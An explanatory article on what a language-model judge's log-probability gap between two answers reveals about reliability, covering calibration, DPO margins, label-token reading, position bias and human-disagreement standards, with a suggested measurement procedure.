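# Is a model's likelihood gap between two answers evidence that its judgment is reliable?

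## What a likelihood gap is and what people infer from it

A likelihood gap is the difference between the log-probabilities that a language model gives to two competing answers. It matters most when a model has to decide which of two texts is better, a job that people used to do by hand and models now do in bulk. A wider gap looks like a firmer opinion, so people may use the width to judge how far to trust the verdict. This sometimes works quite well, but whether it works in a given case depends on facts that the gap doesn't contain.

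### From two log-probabilities to one probability

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a single letter. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and the softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability. Since a probability is never above 1, a log-probability is never above 0. A value of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means an even chance, and −2.3 means one chance in ten. People who read these numbers as confidence are following the model makers' own guidance. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains that a value closer to 0 indicates higher confidence, and OpenAI's *using logprobs* presents log-probabilities as a way to assess confidence in classification.

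A judge is a language model used to decide which of two answers is better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) set out what is still roughly the usual format. Its prompt contains a conversation, a principle for choosing (such as which reply is less harmful), two candidate replies labelled (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:". A label should come next, so people use the log-probabilities of the two labels as a proxy for the model's judgment of the replies.

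Suppose they come out at −0.15 for A and −2.15 for B. The gap is

$$g = \log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B}) = -0.15 - (-2.15) = 2 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit for natural logarithms. As plain probabilities the two numbers are 0.861 and 0.116, and the missing 0.023 belongs to tokens that are neither label. Setting that remainder aside, A's share of what is left is 0.861 / (0.861 + 0.116), or 0.88. This is the preference probability. The logistic function gives it directly from the gap:

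$$\text{preference probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

This follows from dividing the top and bottom of A's share by P(A), since P(B)/P(A) is $e^{-g}$. Logits give the same result because the softmax shifts every logit by the same constant, which cancels in the subtraction.

| Gap in nats | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.993 |

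Each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which moves the probability a lot near the middle and hardly at all near the ends. In the other direction the gap is the log-odds of the preference, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) defines its preference score in exactly this way. The sign of the gap is the choice and its size is the strength of the choice. A gap of −2 gives a preference probability of 0.12, which means that the judge picks B, with a confidence of 0.88. (Confidence here always belongs to the answer the judge picked, so it never falls below 0.5.)

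The verdict alone leaves out most of the information in the judge's probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes it as a "one-bit degradation" of the distribution behind it. A judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.51 prints the same verdict as one that gives it 0.99.

### What people do with it

The most direct use is triage, where an operator accepts the verdict if the confidence is high and otherwise sends the pair to a stronger judge or a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. JEV's probabilities come from the service itself and aren't token log-probabilities, but the threshold works the same way. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31% of 1,610 held-out pairs to OpenAI's GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of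 the fee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies the case where there is no stronger judge to call and the weak one abstains instead.

People also use the gap to weight votes. In a panel of judges, each label can be scored by the summed confidence of the judges that picked it instead of by their number, so two judges at 0.95 outvote three at 0.55. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) include this method among their baselines in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The extra information may help. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), keeping each model's whole answer distribution instead of only its top answer improved majority voting by 8.4 points.

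The gap is also used in training, where its effects extend furthest. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give each answer a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the same logistic function converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. The preferences traditionally came from people. Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a judge's, and used the judge's normalised probabilities as the targets. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did much the same with the labels "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of presentation. They pointed out that training a reward model on such labels is a form of distillation, with the judge as the teacher (a model whose outputs or verdicts train another model) and the reward model as its student. *Preference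 Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists the same method among its ways of getting soft preference scores.

Here the student learns to reproduce the size of the teacher's gap. A target of 0.6 pulls the difference between the student's two scores towards 0.4 nats, and a target of 0.98 pulls it towards 3.9. If the teacher's 0.98 was overconfident, the student learns to be overconfident too. Bai and colleagues found that soft targets worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, and they suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. But when they had the judge write out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually committed to one option, and the probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1. They ended up forcing those probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, which suggests they didn't trust the extreme values.

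### Three claims that pass for one

The statement "a large gap means a reliable judgment" combines at least three claims, and one can be true of a judge when the others are false.

Discrimination is the claim that verdicts with large gaps are correct more often than verdicts with small gaps. It depends only on the order of the gaps, not their exact sizes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports it as an approximate regularity within a single model: samples with higher confidence tended to have higher accuracy, even before the confidence scores were corrected. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found an exception in three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model used as judges, where confidence based on log-probabilities was higher on errors than on correct verdicts. Anyone who escalated only the least confident verdicts of such a judge would keep the ones more likely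 to be wrong.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration requires more than a good ranking, and judges often fall short of it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the pairs on which a judge's log-probabilities most strongly favoured answer A had an average preference probability of 0.98, but A won 61% of them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports a less overconfident judge, which predicted which answer a particular student would like. When its confidence was between 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 0.80, human raters chose the answer it favoured 66% of the time.

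Comparability is the claim that a gap of 2 nats from one model deserves the same trust as a gap of 2 nats from another. Every confidence-weighted vote depends on this claim, though it usually goes unstated. Badshah and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, their judges Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same accuracy, 75.2% and 75.5%, but confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 0.234 for the first and 0.185 for the second. Hao and colleagues treat confidence as comparable across models, but only after calibrating each model on labelled examples.

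These don't always go together. In an invented case, judges X and Y each rule on the same 200 pairs, for which the right answers are known.

| Judge | Gap in nats | Confidence | Verdicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0.95 | 100 | 80 |
| X | 1 | 0.73 | 100 | 60 |
| Y | 1 | 0.73 | 100 | 90 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.60 | 100 | 70 |

Both judges discriminate. X is right more often at 3 nats than at 1, and Y is right more often at 1 than at 0.4, so someone who used either judge alone and escalated its narrow gaps would do well. Neither is calibrated. A gap of 3 nats implies a 95% probability of being right, but X is right 80% of the time at that gap. A gap of 1 nat implies 73%, but Y is right 90% of the time. Gaps from the two judges also aren't comparable, since a gap of 1 nat corresponds to 60% accuracy for X and 90% for Y.

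On a new pair, X favours answer A by 3 nats and Y favours answer B by 1. Because X's gap is larger, adding the two leaves 2 nats for A, a preference probability of 0.88. The judges' track records, however, favour B. If the two judges err independently, and are as reliable when the right answer is A as when it is B, the chance of this disagreement is proportional to 0.8 × 0.1 if A is better and to 0.2 × 0.9 if B is better. B is therefore the better answer with probability 0.69.

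Doubling every one of X's gaps would not change its verdicts or the order of its confidences, so its accuracy and discrimination would stay the same, but its stated confidence would rise from 0.95 to 0.998. However well a model's confidences rank its answers, the values themselves can therefore still be badly wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. A judge that reports 0.75 every time and is right three times in four is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. If both models are calibrated on the same kind of question, though, their confidences are comparable.

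### How a gap becomes evidence

A likelihood gap describes the model's output distribution. The model's weights and the prompt determine the gap, so with those fixed, it would be the same whether A were better, B were better, or the question had no answer.

The likelihood gap can also change when the two answers stay the same. Swapping their order can change it, so Badshah and colleagues show the judge every pair in both orders. The reply format can change it too. Qi and colleagues report that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge has to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Post-training also changes the gap. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) call a logit difference an "uncalibrated scalar margin" because nobody trained those logits to match the share of people who prefer each answer.

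A likelihood gap can still carry information about whether an answer is correct. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. To test whether wide gaps merely mark easy questions, the researchers gave models that accept images simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two patches had the higher contrast. They made many images at each level of difficulty that differed only in irrelevant detail. Among equally hard images, answers with wider gaps were still more likely to be correct. The same was true when models compared the populations of two cities, at a given ratio between the populations, although one model got only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right overall. In both tasks the researchers could check every answer against the facts, which is not possible when a model judges which of two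 essays is better.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have degrees of belief at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that they do, but also that current experiments may fail to measure them. This section doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a likelihood gap can be checked against correct answers whether or not it reflects a belief, just as a barometer's readings can be checked against the weather.

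For a judge the equivalent comparison is a count of right and wrong verdicts at each level of confidence, and Bayes' rule shows what the count is for:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid g)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid g)} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(g \mid \text{correct})}{P(g \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction measures all the evidence the gap provides about whether the verdict is right. If gaps of a given size are equally common among right and wrong verdicts, the fraction equals 1, and a gap of that size is no evidence either way, however wide it is. To find the fraction, someone has to collect verdicts, check them against a standard of correctness, and count how often gaps of that size occur among the right ones and the wrong ones. It can't be calculated from the gap alone.

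Li and colleagues compared JEV's confidence with its accuracy on 4,850 benchmark items. JEV was right on about 88.5% of them, or odds of nearly 8 to 1. At a confidence of 1 it was right on 97.8%, or about 44 to 1, so the odds were nearly 6 times higher. Below 0.6 it was right on 55.1%, or about 1.2 to 1. On these items, JEV's confidence is strong evidence of whether its answer is right. They then gave it 200 general responses and asked it to spot the fabricated ones without any reference text. Its average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. The benchmark results therefore did not show how reliable its confidence would be on this task, which fits the paper's description of calibration as "an empirical property of a model, a task, and an elicitation procedure".

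## Reading the gap from a model

People read the likelihood gap from a model in several ways. For the same model and the same two answers, these methods can give gaps that differ by a factor of six, or even in sign. A judge's record of right and wrong verdicts therefore applies only to gaps read with the method used to compile it.

### Naming an answer or writing it

The label gap compares "A" with "B" as the next token, after a prompt that contains both answers. The other common reading leaves out the judging prompt altogether. The model gets only the original question, and software adds up the log-probability of every token in an answer, as though the model were writing that answer itself:

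$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_k \log P(\text{token}_k \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

The difference between two of these sums, the full-answer gap, is also in nats, but it measures which answer the model would be likelier to write, whereas the label gap measures which one it would pick as better. People can recognise a better joke than they could have made up, and there is no reason to expect the two gaps to agree for a model either.

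The gap between full answers also depends on their lengths. Suppose the first answer has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the second has 60 tokens with an average of −0.8. The totals are −40 and −48, so the first answer scores 8 nats higher, which the logistic function converts to a preference probability of 0.9997. If each total is divided by its number of tokens, the second answer scores higher by 0.2 nats per token. Its tokens are more predictable on average, but its total is lower because it has more of them and each one lowers the total.

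Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested both the total and the per-token average on four chat models, using the AlpacaFarm preference dataset. The total was higher for the preferred answer in 40% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The per-token average was higher for the preferred answer in 53% or 54%. The total probably did so badly because preferred answers are usually longer.

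Unlike the total log-likelihood, the per-token average isn't the logarithm of a real probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the length-normalised likelihood as the ordinary likelihood raised to the power of one over the number of tokens, and the average is the logarithm of that. Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone would sample text from this normalised version. *SimPO* (2024), a method for training models on preference pairs, uses the average times a constant as its reward. Putting a gap of 0.2 nats per token through the logistic function gives 0.55, but that isn't a useful preference probability until someone has fitted a scale for it.

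The likelihood gap can also mislead because a model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "television" 0.35, and the options are "computer" and "television". "Television" has a log-likelihood 0.15 nats higher, although "computer" and "PC", which can mean the same thing, have a combined probability of 0.55. The paper proposes dividing each option's probability by its probability in the same kind of task without the particular question, so that a rare phrase isn't penalised for being rare. The problem is much worse for a whole paragraph, because it can be worded in countless ways and the likelihood belongs to just one of them.

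### The gap relative to a reference model

One way to remove some of this is to subtract the same gap as measured on another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this during training. It is a method for training a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model first. It starts from a copy of the model, the reference, and measures how far the trained model has moved away from it. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a question $x$, the DPO margin is

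$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's likelihood, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. In words, the margin is the model's full-answer gap minus the reference model's full-answer gap, times $\beta$. The reward of a single answer has one more term, but *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that this term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

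Any effect that is equal in both models' log-likelihoods also cancels. If an answer's length lowers its log-likelihood by 48 nats under both models, the length doesn't affect the margin. But the margin can then disagree with the likelihoods. Suppose the reference model's gap is −12 nats, the trained model's is −8, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The margin is then +0.4, which gives the first answer a preference probability of 0.60, although the trained model is still far more likely to write the second. Training would have to raise the margin above 1.2 to make the first answer more likely.

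DPO seldom corrects a pair of answers that a model ranks wrongly by likelihood. Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. When the model did best on held-out data, it had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already in the right order. The margin can even grow while both answers become less likely, a side effect that *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tries to prevent. So a statement that a DPO model "prefers" an answer is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it is based on a margin or a plain likelihood gap.

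A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and finding one is generally much harder than checking one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained another small Pythia model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, its margin favored the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model produced no valid routes when it had to write them itself. The margin depends on how far training changed each answer's likelihood, so it can be right about answers the model would almost never write.

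On ordinary text the margin does less well. The most tightly controlled comparison is in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same preferences between summaries, in the same order. The DPO margin agreed less often with the held-out preferences, across three model sizes and four random seeds. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found a similar difference on a harder test. They took four answers in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each one, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The margin of a DPO model built on Llama-3.1-8B picked the fitting answer in 55.4% of pairs, against 62.7% for a reward model built on the same base. (The design of the benchmark fixes the right answers here, not a vote among people.)

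By contrast, *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a model detects small errors regardless of style, reports that DPO models beat their reward-model counterparts. The experiments by Razin and colleagues may partly explain the conflicting results. The researchers trained both kinds of model from the same six starting models on the same data, and found that the DPO margin relies more on the particular tokens in an answer. The margin was less accurate than the reward model when they paraphrased or translated the answers, but about as accurate or more accurate when they moved to mathematics and code, two of the four areas in RM-Bench.

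All of this assumes that the reference model is available. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, notes that some developers don't clearly document which reference they used. When it scored ten DPO models without their references, their results got clearly worse. Without the reference, the margin is again a plain full-answer gap, so the length problem returns.

### When the label isn't the verdict

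Label tokens avoid most of these difficulties in judging. Each label is one token long, so length doesn't affect the gap, and there are only a few ways to write "A". But this method assumes that the model is about to give its verdict at the position where the software reads the probabilities, which is often false.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's likeliest first token was an answer label. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this happened 9.5% of the time. Otherwise, some other token was likelier than any of the labels being compared. Picking the likeliest label still gave the right answer to 63.1% of all the questions. The researchers then began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer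 is:". The likeliest next token was now a label 99.3% of the time, accuracy rose to 68.4%, and the average distance between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.206 to 0.129. With the same opening, Phi-4-14B's likeliest next token was a label on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. Asking the model in the prompt to reply only with an option had inconsistent effects, raising Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowering Mistral-Nemo-12B's from 65.1% to 58.1%.

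The gap doesn't show how much probability the labels hold in total. Label probabilities of 0.86 and 0.116 give 2 nats, and so do 0.0086 and 0.00116, so it makes sense to record the sum of the label probabilities next to the gap. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a bound: if the probability outside the labels is smaller than the difference between the top two labels, other wordings of the same answers can't have changed the verdict. In the earlier example, with 0.861 for A and 0.116 for B, only 0.023 lies elsewhere and the difference is 0.745, so the verdict is safe. The gap would also change little, to 1.82 nats if all of the remainder belonged to B or 2.03 if it all belonged to A.

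When a capable chat model is given a clear question, it often leaves very little probability for words other than the expected answers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used prompts that call for one of a few words, such as "red" or "blue", and found that chat models nearly always put more probability on those words than did their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. This didn't make the probabilities accurate.

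Even when the first token is a valid label, it may not match the answer the model gives in its full reply. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token reads as label A but the answer is C. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders, and compared the likeliest first label with the choice in the full reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13.3% for Llama-2-70B. Refusals accounted for a good part of this, because a model that declines to give an opinion still has a likeliest label. On MMLU, where refusing makes little sense, the mismatch rate still ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%.

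These models date from 2023, and newer ones follow formats better, but one of the causes, a sample reply in the prompt, could affect any model. When the prompt contained a sample reply reading "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's most likely label was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt asked it to start with a single letter. A likelihood gap read with the sample reply in place would have measured the sample's influence. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more stable than first-token readings when the researchers changed the prompt, except in a model whose first token and text already agreed.

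A very sharp probability distribution over the first token may only reflect a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured how Gemma4-31B-it, a chat model, starts its solutions to school mathematics problems. The most likely opening token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, a gap of 15 nats. Forcing the model to begin with the twentieth barely changed how often it got the right answer. In the base version, the probabilities were much flatter, but accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth. The first token of a judge's reply can also be an opening of this kind rather than a verdict.

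Published methods don't always measure the gap where the verdict letter appears. Badshah and colleagues ask the judge to give its verdict as "A" or "B" in brackets, but they take the scores of the bare letters at the first position, where a judge that follows the instruction would print a bracket. Their readings still separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than chance. Someone who reads the scores at the letter after the brackets is measuring a different gap.

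### Both orders

Suppose a judge gives an answer a preference probability of 0.98 when it comes first and 0.30 when the same answer comes second. A single reading would give either a gap of 3.9 nats in its favour or one of 0.8 nats against it. Badshah and colleagues average the two probabilities,

$$\bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{first}} + p_{\text{second}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 + 0.30) = 0.64,$$

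which corresponds to a gap of 0.6 nats. They then compute what they call bidirectional preference entropy, a measure of how undecided the averaged judgment is:

$$s = -\left[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\right]$$

The entropy is 0 when the judge is certain of the same answer in both orders and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at $\bar{p} = 0.5$. For the example it is 0.65, whereas the first reading alone would have given 0.10. Entropy ranks pairs in the reverse order of confidence, so the benefit comes from averaging the two orders.

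Averaging the two gaps instead of the two probabilities gives (3.9 − 0.8) / 2, or about 1.5 nats, which is a preference probability of 0.82. If position simply adds a fixed number of nats to whichever answer comes first, averaging the gaps cancels that effect exactly, while averaging the probabilities leaves the result too close to 0.5. But if a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, the lower number from averaging the probabilities is probably more appropriate. Finding out which method is better for a given judge requires a comparison with correct answers, and a report of an "order-averaged gap" should state which method it used.

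Turning each reading into a verdict before combining them is clearly worse than combining the probabilities first. In the example, the two verdicts contradict each other and cancel to a tie, although the probabilities lean towards the answer that scored 0.98. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared both methods using Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that could also declare a tie. On RewardBench, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities and then took the most likely verdict.

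Averaging the two orders can also hide position bias. A judge that gives 0.64 in both orders gets the same entropy as one that gives 0.98 in one order and 0.30 in the other, though the first has a mild preference and the second is strongly affected by position. Keeping both numbers takes no extra computation. In the RewardBench tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the average difference between orders was roughly four times as large for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-4o, so a single-order gap from a small judge is especially hard to interpret.

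### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation before the judgment. In Bai and colleagues' work, this step drove the label probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the effect across four judges and two benchmarks, comparing prompts that asked for a short explanation first with prompts that asked for the judgment alone.

For two of the judges, they report the spread (standard deviation) of the judgment distribution, with the options placed on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages when the judge had to state which of two answers was better.

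| Judge and benchmark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

With two labels, a spread of 0.065 corresponds to a gap of about 5.5 nats, and a spread of 0.002 to about 12. These spreads are averages over many pairs, so the conversion is rough, but it shows that GPT-4o already put nearly all its probability on one label without reasoning, and that almost no spread remained with reasoning.

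The effect of reasoning on accuracy depended on the judge. On RewardBench, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.6% to 74.2%. On MT-Bench, it helped GPT-4o slightly. The squared error of the preference probabilities, which penalises confident mistakes, showed the same pattern on RewardBench. With reasoning, it rose from 0.077 to 0.094 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.214 to 0.187 for Llama. So with a small judge, there may be a trade-off between a better verdict and a more informative gap. One way to avoid it is to have the judge score each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning, and compare the average scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% accuracy on RewardBench this way, but a difference between average scores is not a gap in nats.

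Reasoning also made disagreements between the two orders more extreme. GPT-4o's average difference between orders on RewardBench hardly changed, but the average squared difference rose from 0.037 without reasoning to 0.083 with it. One would expect this if the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflicted less often but by a wider margin.

The collapse makes more sense once the probability is written out in full. If $r$ stands for a possible piece of reasoning, then

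$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{A} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

Reading the label after one explanation $r$ gives only $P(\text{A} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$, which leaves out all the other explanations the model might have written. Suppose 70% of a judge's explanations favour A, 30% favour B, and the favoured label gets a probability of 0.99 after each one. Any single run then shows a gap of 4.6 nats in one direction or the other. But the probability of A across all explanations is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, a gap of only 0.8 nats. Sampling many explanations and averaging the label probabilities would estimate this overall probability, though it requires running the judge many times.

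### A measuring procedure

For a judge that compares two answers and makes its token probabilities available, the following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. Ask for the verdict without an explanation, and don't include a sample reply that contains a label. If the judge needs to reason, sample several explanations and average the label probabilities over them.
2. Start the reply for the model with a phrase such as "The better answer is:", so that a label is the natural next token. Where the service doesn't allow this, find the position at which the label actually appears and read the probabilities there.
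3. Add together the probabilities of variants of the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Some services list only the 20 likeliest tokens. If the losing label isn't among them, the probability of the twentieth token sets an upper limit on it, and the gap is only a minimum.
4. Record the total probability on the two labels. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had to search a reply for the verdict, they accepted only positions where judgment tokens held more than half the probability, which is a reasonable minimum. Below that, change the prompt instead of rescaling what is left.
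5. On a sample of pairs, let the model finish its reply and check that the text picks the same answer as the label.
6. Run every pair in both orders, keep both probabilities, average them, and convert the average to a gap with $\ln[\bar{p}/(1-\bar{p})]$.
7. Store the model version and the exact prompt with the results, and use the same ones when checking the gap against correct answers.

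## Scoring the gap against a standard of correctness

Checking a likelihood gap against correct answers requires knowing what the correct answers are. This is easy for arithmetic. But when a model compares two replies to someone asking how to deal with a difficult brother, "correct" could mean the reply most people prefer or the share of people who prefer it, or there might be no correct answer. A gap can be too wide by one of these standards and too narrow by another, so an evaluator has to choose a standard before scoring the gap.

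### What counts as correct

The simplest standard is a checkable answer. JudgeBench, which Tian and colleagues used to test their judges, has 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. A perfect judge would have an infinite gap on every pair. For a real judge, the ideal gap is the log-odds that its pick is correct, given what it can work out. If it gets three out of four pairs of some kind right and can't distinguish those pairs any further, the ideal gap on each is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

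When nobody can check the answer, evaluators often ask several people and count the most popular answer as correct. The ideal gap is then the log-odds that the judge has picked the most popular answer. If the judge can predict with certainty that most people prefer A, its ideal gap is infinite, whether 60% of people prefer A or everyone does.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that scoring confidence against the majority answer can be badly misleading when people disagree. It uses ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The paper scores an imaginary "oracle" that reports the actual vote shares for every pair. The oracle's top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence averages only about 0.75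 because people disagree. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy, is therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, a small text classifier, got only 74% of the pairs right but had an ECE of 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than an oracle that predicts people's votes perfectly.

The obvious repair is to make the vote share itself the target. Li and colleagues, in *Judging with Confidence*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from a given population prefers one answer to the other. Writing $p^*$ for the share who prefer A, the ideal gap is

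$$g^* = \ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

If 60% of people prefer A, the gap that matches their preferences is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 nats. A judge that prefers A with probability 0.95 has a gap of 2.94 nats, about seven times as large. It agrees with the majority, but its gap would be correct only if 95% of people preferred A.

A share must be measured over a specified population. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives examples including a system's users in one region, women over 45 and licensed radiologists. Radiologists and their patients may well split differently over two explanations of a scan, in which case no single gap is right for both groups.

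Estimating a share accurately also takes many votes. With $m$ randomly chosen annotators, the estimate has a variance of $p^*(1-p^*)/m$. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten annotators and 5 with a hundred. Few datasets have nearly that many votes per pair. Li and colleagues got theirs by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to vote ten times on each test pair under randomly drawn personas, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user. Their main results therefore compare judges with one model's votes under different personas, and human shares could be quite different.

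Sometimes even the share of people who pick an answer is the wrong target. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable, and note that forcing people to pick one option hides this. Suppose 60% of people accept only A and 40% accept only B. In another population, 20% accept only A, and the other 80% accept both answers and pick A half the time. A forced choice gives 60% for A in both cases, although the first population is divided and most of the second would accept either answer. No gap is ideal here as a measure of which answer is better. At most, it can be judged as a forecast of what people pick when they have to choose. People may also deny that a vote could settle the question, as many would for euthanasia.

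Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. This can change which judge looks best. When they had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments, the judge chosen with the usual validation method did 34% worse than the one chosen with their method.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

In practice the standard is often a single person's choice. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, note that recent datasets have begun to collect only one human label per item. This puts a ceiling on how well any judge can do. If a share $p^*$ of people prefer A, the best a judge can do is always pick the more popular answer, and it will then agree with a randomly chosen annotator with probability

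$$\max(p^*,\, 1-p^*)$$

If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, a judge that always picks the more popular one agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other with probability $p^{*2} + (1-p^*)^2$, where $p^*$ is the share who prefer the more popular answer, which is 52% here. So a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting which answer is more popular.

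In its human check, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of annotators agreed 56.0% of the time, and the majority's share of the votes averaged 65.2%. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would therefore have agreed with a randomly chosen panel member 65.2% of the time. The model agreed with the majority vote on 72.0% of items, but the 65.2% limit doesn't apply to that figure, because agreement with the majority can reach 100%. Small panels also make people look more united than they are. If three people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would have 75% of the votes on average.

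Suppose a judge picks A with a confidence of 0.95 on 100 pairs, and 60% of people prefer A on every one. The judge is right on all 100 pairs when scored against the majority, so it is slightly underconfident. It is right on only about 60 when scored against one random annotator per pair, so it is very overconfident. A claim that a judge is overconfident therefore means little without the standard. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), for example, measures confidence against individual human choices between chatbot answers and leaves out ties.

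Single votes are still useful, because a judge that gives the true share for every pair will be calibrated against them. But a calibrated judge can be wrong about every pair. If the true share is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.3 for the other half, a judge that gives 0.6 for all of them is calibrated. Detecting these errors takes several votes per pair.

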